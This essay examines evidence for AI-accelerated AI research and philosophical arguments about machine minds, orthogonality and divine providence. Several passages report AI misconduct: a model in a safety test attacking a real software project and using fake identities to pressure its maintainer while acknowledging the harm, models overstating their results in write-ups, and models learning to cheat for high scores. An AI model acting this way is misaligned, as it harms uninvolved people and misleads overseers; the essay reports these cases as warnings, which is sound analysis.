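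Ord's point applies to growth curves in general. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, and measurements cover only part of the curve. Slow growth can speed up later, and fast growth can slow down. An exponent above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion.

The growth of the human population, which misled forecasters in 1960, shows that a long acceleration can end. According to Davidson and colleagues, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the beginning of the Common Era, and the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. That series covers two thousand years, far more data than anyone will have about AI. Yet the population has grown by less than a third since the last doubling ended in 2000.

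Small measurement errors add to the difficulty. If the first doubling again takes 12 months, ten doublings take 113 months with an exponent of 1.02 and 128 months with an exponent of 0.98. Researchers with noisy data could easily fail to tell the two apart even after a thousandfold improvement. But the process with the higher exponent reaches infinity after about 73 years, while in the other each doubling takes longer than the last.

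Progress in chess can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, but the choice of scale is less of a problem for singularities. A quantity goes to infinity by some date exactly when its logarithm does, so switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change whether there is a singularity.

Measurement is still useful, but it would help to measure other things as well, such as whether the exponent is rising or falling and how long each generation takes. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If training a new model still took six months, a hundred generations could not pass in a weekend.

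### From human speed to a plateau

Ord uses these limits to sketch how an explosion might go. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so progress becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time nears its minimum, the growth rate stops climbing and progress is exponential again, but at a higher rate. Finally, A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

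In the simplest equation for the levelling off, the growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. When A is 1 per cent of K, the growth rate is only 1 per cent below its maximum, so the ceiling would be hard to detect in the data. When A reaches half of K, the growth rate is half its maximum. Davidson and colleagues also expect any period of acceleration to be part of an S-shaped curve.

The order of these phases isn't certain. If the ceiling is low, A could level off before research reaches machine speed. Ord considers his version plausible because he thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, but he accepts that other shapes are possible.

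### Danger without infinity

Hardly anyone who works on these models believes that capability will become infinite, so an argument against a mathematical singularity does little to remove the fear. As Ord points out, a single tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if progress accelerated no further.

Forethought's model has a similar jump once AI has fully automated AI research, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast. In the middle of the range the model allows, software then improves eight times as fast as before. If it had been doubling every three months, it would now double about every 11 days, even if later doublings came no faster.

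Acceleration can add little to such a jump. In the same model, the returns ratio falls by a fixed amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If the ratio starts at 1.2 and the limit is 30 doublings away, the ratio drops to 1 after five doublings. With the model's typical allowance for duplication and experiments, the fastest doubling takes only about 10 per cent less time than the first, and progress then slows. With all its assumptions allowed to vary, the model gives about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' progress in a single year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress. Both figures assume nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe.

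λ and β determine whether each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, but not how many doublings there will be. An explosion that accelerated for five doublings and then stopped would make AI 32 times as efficient, while growth that never accelerated but continued for 30 doublings would make it about a billion times as efficient. λ and β also don't determine how much the doublings would improve what AI can do. Ord notes that even unlimited efficiency might leave AI weak at tasks where nobody has a clear way to grade the answers.

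## What measurements of AI progress show

Researchers inside and outside the AI companies have been trying to measure whether AI research is speeding up. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse, because each could be mistaken for evidence of an intelligence explosion. There is good evidence for the first, that AI is improving faster than before, at least on some kinds of task. There is weaker but still considerable evidence for the second, that AI's own work is causing part of the speedup. Nobody has shown the third, that this feedback sustains itself because each generation of AI adds enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

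### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The fullest evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

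METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but this is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main published support is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

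Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. People who can test only public models may therefore miss part of the acceleration.

The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable choices in METR's analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is measurement error. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Scripps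 News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own staff did not entirely agree.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing "a roadmap for others to go faster" would increase the risks METR worries about. That is a reasonable argument, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement. METR admitted that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, even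 though they could see what had been redacted.

### Longer tasks, and a speed-up that came earlier

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. When METR introduced it in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon grew from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for the best public models by November 2026. At the old rate, it would have reached only about seven hours. The comparison is not exact, because METR has added new and harder tasks.

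These tasks have answers that METR can check, which also makes them easy to train on. A developer can let a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass the tests. Nobody can easily do the same for choosing a research direction. METR therefore also tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored these tests and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

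AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, and it cites a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. AI was contributing very little at the time, and even in January 2025 it wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code. So human researchers can nearly double the pace of progress by finding a good new method, and a second doubling could have a similar cause. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

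In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, a test in which models cannot use outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The speed-up may therefore be narrower than it appears from the headline figures.

### Whether more computing power explains it

The companies have also been spending far more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. More revenue pays for more chips. If the chips explain the faster progress, that progress could continue only as long as spending kept rising, no matter how much AI contributed to research.

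Computing power was already growing quickly before October 2025, so it can explain a change of pace only if its growth sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. Other extra spending could still explain it, since a company can also run more experiments, hire more people or buy better data. METR saw figures on staffing and on several kinds of computing, but readers cannot tell how well it separated their effects.

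Time horizons measure what a finished model can do, so they do not show whether its developer improved it with a clever idea or a larger budget.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. Using these figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

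Computing power alone could hardly have caused this acceleration. Under the standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the previous one did, so progress should slow down if computing power grows at a steady rate. To lower the loss seven times as fast through computing power alone, a company that had been quadrupling its computing power every year would have to start multiplying it by more than 4⁷, or about 16,000, every year. Better methods or better data must have caused most of the acceleration.

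The figures do not show whether people or AI found the improvements. Training on more or better code would lower this loss without necessarily making a model better at anything else, and people could have made that change. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which is after the period the data cover.

### Where progress has not sped up

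In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

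This is strong evidence against assuming that a company will progress faster once AI writes its code, though it comes from a company reporting on itself using its own index. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His remark seems to conflict with the October report, but both could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, Google DeepMind may need AI's help just to keep progress steady, as the chip industry needed ever more researchers to sustain Moore's law. AI's contribution may also have grown during the autumn.

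The public record of discoveries is similarly uneven. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the pace of discovery around January 2026 and found the clearest one in computer security. Developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI had found at least 18 of those 39. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, and has produced more striking results since.

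Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in the improvement of algorithms, which matter more for self-improvement. One of their seven series follows nanoGPT, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between 2019 and 2026 the training time fell about 700-fold, but the five contributions attributed to AI account for a fairly small share of the reduction. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in pace. Cunningham and Rush found the lack of a clear acceleration puzzling, since AI had broken records on individual optimisation problems at trivial cost.

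The laboratories may be keeping their discoveries secret. They have strong commercial reasons to, and they can spend far more on each problem than hobbyists do. The public record therefore can't rule out an acceleration inside the laboratories, but it is evidence against the idea that capable AI speeds up every kind of research as soon as it becomes available.

### How much of the speed-up AI causes

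METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80 per cent. On that estimate, if the company is progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR describes the 80 per cent figure as very uncertain, and it rests partly on evidence that nobody else can see.

METR's interviews with Anthropic staff are consistent with AI having a large but limited effect on research. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still less important. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older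 model. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because a 12-fold gain in individual productivity does not make a company move 12 times as fast.

Experience has made METR wary of surveys that ask people how much AI helps their work. In its randomised trial, published in July 2025, experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed AI tools. The tools have improved enormously since, so the result is weak evidence about programmers today. But METR has struggled to repeat the experiment, because AI use has spread so widely that the people and tasks still available for a comparison are no longer typical. In a 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR warned that this may be too high. In May 2026, METR also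 criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

The amount of code written is not a reliable measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that individual researchers are getting more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it for less valuable purposes, such as testing product ideas they would once have dismissed, so progress may have increased much less than the amount of code.

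Perhaps the most telling survey is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, but computing power is so scarce in AI research that few people would offer nearly a third of it for a tool they thought was of little use.

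Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's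 early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement shows that people with access to the redacted evidence take further acceleration seriously. It does not measure how much AI has already contributed, although some people have read it that way.

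### What AI can do by itself

A loop that depends on human researchers can still speed up, but it can't run much faster than they do. It therefore matters how much of the research AI can carry out alone. OpenAI's internal records contain the best published data. They give the share of research tasks that agents completed without help in 2026, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Human working time | March | October |
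|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task agents could handle at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Performance varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them.

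Yet these figures are far lower than benchmark results would suggest. The best models METR tested succeed half the time on test tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems because they have to be scored automatically, and real work is messier. He also finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. The gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon of 27 hours as three days of an employee's work, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since success rates on real tasks are also rising quickly.

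In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence about whether AI can invent such methods.

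Epoch's experiment is the most direct evidence that AI could not yet replace the people who find new training methods. But it covers only one method, and a leading laboratory can spend much more than Epoch did. Fable 5's score may also be misleadingly low, because Anthropic had limited the public model's usefulness for developing frontier language models. The experiment would be more informative if a laboratory repeated it with an unrestricted internal model.

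Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. Still, METR found a similar failure when it asked models to design tests. AI could build what the research required but couldn't yet judge what was worth building or whether the result was any good.

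### Whether the loop sustains itself

The matter depends on whether each improvement in AI adds more to research than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes away, and none of these studies measures that. Garicano and Imas estimate that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, but this addresses only the difficulty. Estimates of this kind compare progress with the research effort behind it, so progress that comes from a bigger budget isn't counted as easier discovery. It remains unknown whether AI can supply enough extra effort to make up for the harder ideas.

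METR looked for obstacles at Anthropic and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it got more detailed information. Even if METR is right, AI could speed up research just once, for example by doubling its pace and keeping it there, which would not be an intelligence explosion.

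Several observations would tell these possibilities apart:

- **The speed-up keeps growing.** If Anthropic's pace rose from twice the old rate to three and then five times, while its staff and its computing power for training and experiments grew no faster than before, AI's contribution would be compounding. If the pace stayed near double despite much better models, it would not be.
- **Each generation of AI helps more than the last.** A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, choosing the teams at random and giving them equal computing power. Repeating this with every new model would show whether the gains were growing or shrinking.
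- **AI invents methods that people then adopt.** Models would have to pass tests like Epoch's repeatedly, on several problems, without having seen the human solution.
- **New generations arrive sooner.** Shorter gaps between models of comparable improvement would show that the slow parts of the process, such as long training runs, were giving way as well.
- **Progress survives a fall in spending.** If investors lost patience and the companies stopped buying so many chips, a loop driven mainly by better software should keep accelerating, while one driven by money should slow down.

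Most of the necessary data already exist inside a few companies. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, and OpenAI thinks the law should require every leading laboratory to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement.

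## Whether a machine could have a mind, whether it would be good, and whether humanity is protected

Measurements can show how fast AI systems improve, but not whether such a system would understand anything, whether greater intelligence would make it good, or whether God would let it destroy humanity. Religious and secular thinkers often start from different answers to these questions, and some of those answers matter much more than others to the fear of an intelligence explosion.

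### Machines that might understand nothing

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a rulebook for Chinese, a language he couldn't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that convince them a Chinese speaker is inside. Searle understands none of the Chinese, and he argued that a computer running a program understands no more than he does.

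Thomists, who follow the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, reach a similar conclusion from a theory of the soul, which Mallett (2025) traces to Aristotle in *Is Artificial Intelligence Impossible?* They argue that people can form general ideas, such as the idea of a triangle, and can choose freely, and that part of the soul must be immaterial because matter alone can do neither. They conclude that a machine, which is only matter, can never be truly intelligent.

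A philosophy teacher writing in Public Discourse (2024) worried that doubts about AI might be a prejudice in favour of creatures like ourselves. The author therefore turned to Aquinas, whose standard of intelligence can't be resemblance to humans, since he thought angels had no bodies but were far more intelligent than people. For Aquinas, an intelligent creature understands the natures of things, such as what a horse is as well as what a particular horse looks like, and has a will that sets its own purposes. The author thinks language models meet neither condition. In the author's view, they recombine descriptions that people have written, and their output, like an echo, isn't speech.

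In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the secular philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the programs of his day on different grounds. He argued that people seldom follow explicit rules and mostly act from practical skill, which they acquire by living in the world with a body. Chalmers answers that this counts only against machines that work by explicit rules. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units, which is what today's neural networks are. A follower of Dreyfus can still object that most of these networks have no bodies.

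Other critics told Chalmers that AI would lack understanding, embodiment or culture. In 2012 Chalmers replied that the argument for an explosion works just as well if "intelligence" means understanding. He argued that a close enough copy of a brain would understand as much as a person does, and that a machine that understood more than people could build one that understood more still. If bodies and culture are essential, engineers can give machines robot bodies and let them interact with one another. This is a good reply to people who think understanding is hard to build, but it won't persuade Searle or the Thomists, who deny that the copy would understand anything.

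The fear doesn't depend on whether a machine could have a mind. Suppose someone passes notes in Chinese into Searle's room, asking how to break into a hospital's computers. If the rulebook is good enough, the answers will work, and the hospital will lose its records even though nobody in the room understood the notes.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, saw something similar when it tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that after the model's first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The attack did not succeed. AISI (2026) says its staff contained the incident within roughly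 an hour of discovering it. A more capable system that behaved this way could do serious damage, whether or not it understood what a maintainer is. It wouldn't need purposes of its own either, since Mythos 5 was pursuing a task that people had given it.

Denying that machines have minds reduces the danger only if there is something mindless machines can never do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed in 1961 that there is. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas thought a human mathematician could see that the statement was true and so surpass any machine that followed the rules. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and if the rules are complicated, perhaps nobody knows that. Any such limit also lies beyond the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI has already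 solved.

Thomists have a similar difficulty. If understanding affects what a thinker can discover, then each new discovery by AI is some evidence that the machine has understanding, or something else with the same effect. If understanding has no such effect, a machine doesn't need it to make those discoveries.

A person can believe that the mind is more than physical and still expect superintelligence. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, yet he doubts that anything in the brain is impossible for engineers to copy.

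Whether machines have minds matters more to how bad the outcome would be. If they don't, a world where they had replaced people would have data centres and factories but nobody to enjoy or care about anything. Chalmers observes that if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, replacing humanity with superior machines would arguably be objectively good, however bad it was for us. Someone who thinks machines understand nothing can't take even that comfort, so they have more reason than Chalmers to dread being replaced.

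### The orthogonality thesis

Many people doubt that a being wiser than any human would be foolish enough to destroy humanity for a trivial aim. The usual answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

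Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A navigation program can find the quickest route to a hospital or to a bank the driver plans to rob, and making it better at finding routes doesn't change the destination. Bostrom thinks the same is true of far more capable systems, with a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

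The philosopher David Hume provides some support, since he held that a belief never moves anyone to act unless they also have a desire. Someone may believe that a charity saves lives and still give it nothing. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about what is good without coming to want anything new.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, though. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them. It might become highly intelligent without forming such beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

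The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a dangerous one. Bostrom warns that it doesn't imply designers can easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they choose. *Arguing Orthogonality* defends a more practical version, that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or through other machines. Neither version establishes which goals training will actually produce, so Christiano's evidence that models learn to cheat for high scores tells us more about the size of the risk than the thesis does.

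The goals needn't be hostile, either. Chalmers describes a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He would not expect people to survive alongside it in the long run. Instrumental convergence helps explain why, since the system would have scientific uses for the land and energy that people need. If it valued humans only as one kind of intelligent life among many, he thinks their chances would be unclear at best.

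### Whether reason leads to goodness

Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume, held that some aims are irrational in themselves and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers finds hope in this view, because if intelligence and rationality rise together, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". He leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also warns that, if Kant is right, a machine might discard its makers' values as irrational, which would make it harder for people to settle its values in advance.

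Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, can be hopeful without relying on Kant. If a superintelligence is good at discovering every other kind of fact, it should be good at discovering moral facts too. Some realists add that nobody can fully grasp a moral fact without being moved by it. If they are right, a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows are impossible, according to *The Domain of Orthogonality*.

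Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man might still plan very well.

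That protects the thesis, but only by using a narrow sense of "intelligence". A system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work would presumably exceed them at moral philosophy too, and a realist can fairly ask how it could do so while missing the moral facts. The step from knowing moral facts to acting on them is harder to defend. Some people seem to know that cruelty is wrong and don't care. A realist may answer that they repeat the words without grasping them. But then grasping a moral fact takes more than reasoning well and giving correct answers, and greater intelligence may not supply the rest.

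Catholic philosophers base their version of the argument on natural law, the doctrine that reason can tell what is good for a creature from the kind of creature it is. *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind* asks why a supremely intelligent being should find mass extermination logical. It answers that the murderous machines in Hollywood films embody voluntarism, a philosophy that puts the will before reason. In Aquinas's account, the intellect comes first and guides the will.

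It isn't clear what natural law would require of a machine, though. People have reason to preserve human life because they are human, but a machine's nature, if it has one, comes from the purposes of its makers. A Thomist also has to choose between two comforting arguments, because if machines have no intellect, as Public Discourse maintains, then intellect can't guide them to the good.

Any of these views would make people safe only if four conditions all held: there are moral truths, the machine discovers them before it does serious damage, they move it to act, and they favour keeping humanity alive. Chalmers's remark about replacement shows that the last condition is open to doubt. Kant thought people must never be treated merely as means, so a Kantian machine would probably spare them, but a machine that found that only happiness has value might prefer to fill the world with happier beings.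 Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each condition, given the ones before it, should be only about 66 per cent sure of all four. The chance of disaster is lower than the remaining third, because developers may manage to give the machine good goals themselves, but a one-in-three chance that the conditions fail is far too high for them to rely on the machine's own moral discoveries.

### Knowing that an action is harmful

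The Mythos 5 incident allowed a small test of whether a machine that recognises harm will refrain from causing it. AISI repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people unconnected with the evaluation, but it kept attempting attacks. Kumari reports that when the model was asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and continued anyway. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models under similar conditions.

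The test is far from perfect, because the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated, so it may not have taken in what it was told, and because Anthropic's usual safeguards were switched off. A Kantian could also say that answering a question about harm correctly isn't moral knowledge. Even so, a system that could say what was wrong with an action often took that action anyway. The wide gap between the models also suggests that how developers train a system matters at least as much as what it can say about right and wrong.

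Aquinas's view of demons and the will implies that no amount of intelligence makes a created being safe. In traditional Christian teaching, demons are angels who rebelled against God, so they are far more intelligent than people. In *Whether the demons' intellect is darkened*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas concluded that their fall did not reduce their natural knowledge at all. But they entirely lost charity, the love of God, and the kind of knowledge that produces it. Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel* quotes his principle that only a will whose very nature is the highest goodness cannot sin, which means that any created will can.

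Aquinas then had to explain how such intelligent beings could choose badly. Stanford's *Thomas Aquinas* notes that the rebel angels supposedly wanted to be God's equals, which they should have seen was impossible. Part of his answer was that passion can't cloud an angel's judgement as it clouds a person's, but an angel can still choose wrongly by failing to consider something relevant. In September 2026 Anthropic's alignment assessment of several other cybersecurity incidents described a comparable fault. Its Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In both cases the agent went wrong despite having enough information, and more intelligence would not obviously have helped, though this doesn't show that a machine can sin.

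The example of the fallen angels only partly supports Bostrom's view. They wanted glory and happiness, which are good, but they were wrong to want them apart from God. Aquinas thought every will seeks what seems good to it, so he would have found it very hard to understand a mind devoted to counting sand.

Anglican Ink's *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025), by the same author as the *Public Discourse* essay, returns to demons. It takes these hostile, superhuman intelligences seriously but ridicules "apocalyptic visions" of an evil artificial one. The two positions are consistent because the article denies that today's AI is intelligent at all. But its reassurance depends entirely on AI lacking a mind, and a machine could attack a hospital without one.

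### Whether God would permit human extinction

Some religious believers think human extinction is impossible, whatever machines are like. Torres (2017) cites a 2009 survey by Bruce Tonn, which found that Christians overwhelmingly do not believe humans will become extinct. Torres thinks Islamic theology implies the same view.

A former Catholic, commenting on *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, an essay by a Catholic priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University, argued that Christians can't accept human extinction as a real possibility while remaining Christian. The commenter cited the creeds, which say that Christ will return to judge "the living and the dead", so some people must still be alive when he comes. Paul likewise expected some believers to be alive to meet Christ, and Jesus promised that the gates of Hades would not prevail against his church.

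The priest's essay defends the opposite view. In Catholic teaching God wants each person to be saved, but a person can refuse, and the priest argues that humanity as a whole may be free to fail too. Until 1945 people had no means of destroying themselves, so theologians had no reason to consider that possibility. The priest thinks they have presumed that humanity will last until an appointed end. But some scholars argue from Christian tradition that God has not fixed the date. Tertullian, a writer of the early Church, prayed for the end to be delayed, which makes little sense if nothing people do can affect it. If people brought about their own extinction, the priest argues, Christians shouldn't assume that Christ would return then to rescue history from their mistake.

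The former Catholic's answer is strong. Scripture says plainly that some individuals will be lost, so theologians have to explain how that can be. It doesn't say this about humanity as a whole, and seems to promise that humanity will survive. A Christian who takes these promises literally has reason to think extinction unlikely, though that reason is only as good as the grounds for trusting the promises.

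Even taken literally, the promises guarantee very little. They require only that somebody survives, and in Genesis only eight people survived the flood. God then promised Noah never to destroy the earth by flood again, but didn't promise to prevent every other disaster. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 struck on the morning of All Saints' Day, and many of those who died were in church. Whatever God's reasons for permitting these things, a believer can't infer from divine goodness that AI will never kill billions.

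The belief can still change an estimate a great deal. Suppose someone would put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 per cent, roughly Hinton's figure, without divine protection. A believer who is certain that God would prevent extinction puts the risk at zero. One who is 90 per cent sure puts it at 1 per cent, because the 10 per cent risk applies only in the one case in ten where there is no such protection. Neither has a reason to lower their estimate of the risk of disasters that leave some people alive. They may even have to raise it, since a takeover that would otherwise have killed everyone might instead leave a few thousand survivors.

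Belief in providence also changes which arguments for caution are persuasive. Longtermists hold that making the distant future go well is one of the most important moral aims, and many fear extinction mainly because it would prevent the lives of countless future people. *Christians and effective altruism* points out that this argument for caution is much weaker for someone who believes existential catastrophe is impossible and the future is sure to be great. It suggests that such a Christian might worry instead about people gradually losing power over their own lives.

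Secular people have no such promise to rely on. *MSLN Reasons to Oppose X-Risks* (2021) observes that if there is no God, nobody else will prevent a catastrophe that people fail to prevent themselves. Humanity's survival so far, which some secular people find reassuring, is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes are unlikely to wipe out a species like ours in any given century. It is almost no evidence about superhuman AI, which didn't exist for any of that time. Also, any species able to look back on its record will find that it has survived, even if the risks were high.

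### Trusting God and taking care

Torres worries that religious belief could lead people to ignore dangers because they think God is in control, or even to welcome them. Some believers may do so, but their own scriptures give them reasons not to. In the Gospel of Matthew, the devil takes Jesus to the top of the temple and tells him to jump, quoting a psalm in which God promises that angels will catch the faithful. Jesus answers with the commandment not to put God to the test, without disputing the promise. A developer who built a machine that might kill everyone, trusting God to step in, would be testing God in the same way while also risking everyone else's life. Muslims have a similar lesson in a saying attributed to Muhammad, in which a man asks whether to tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and the Prophet tells him to tie it and trust in God.

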